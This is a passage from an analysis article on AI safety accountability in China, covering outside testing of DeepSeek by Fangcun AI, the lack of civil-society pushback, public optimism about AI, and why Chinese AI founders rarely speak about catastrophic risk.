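Scientists in China can also test what the companies release. Fangcun AI, the safety group with roots at Tsinghua, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October and published the results, which The Straits Times calls unusual for a Chinese group assessing a Chinese model. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek. It used the same public interface as any customer, so it could examine only what DeepSeek had decided to offer. China relies on security assessments and outside testing, but it has not proposed, as Anthropic has, placing independent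 monitors inside companies.

### The missing resistance

Yaqiu Wang's argument covers the wider society as well as founders. In the United States, she writes, courts, journalists, unions, parents, environmental groups and local communities push back against AI companies. Parents have sued over chatbots they blame for their children's suicides. China has almost none of this pushback. Since 2012 the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists, so people have few ways to turn private worries into public pressure.

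In a KPMG study of 47 countries, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Wang thinks nobody should take the Chinese figure at face value, because the state censors debate about AI. It has removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and others that warned that creative work would get worse.

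She is right that censorship makes the figure hard to interpret, but that doesn't mean most people secretly object. Tse gives an ordinary reason for the optimism. His parents were born in Fujian province around the 1960s, and China's income per person has grown more than 140-fold in their lifetime. People who have lived through that may expect new technology to help them. He also cites a survey in which the Chinese public accepted that general AI might pose an existential risk but still wanted it developed, because they thought the risks were largely controllable.

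The state also permits some complaints. Chinese media widely discussed a court's ruling that a company could not dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. Professors, at least, also seem to be allowed to discuss loss of control. So the lack of resistance doesn't explain why company leaders avoid the subject, though it does explain why they face so few consequences for avoiding it.

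American company leaders have often spoken publicly about catastrophic AI risk because someone could demand an answer. Amodei described threats to humanity before a Senate committee, and Musk testified to a jury that AI could kill everyone. Chinese founders rarely face hostile questions from elected politicians, plaintiffs' lawyers or reporters whom the authorities can't stop. Beijing reportedly told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. Hardly anyone in China can make DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, say publicly how dangerous he thinks his models could become, and officials who could ask him privately don't have to publish his answers.
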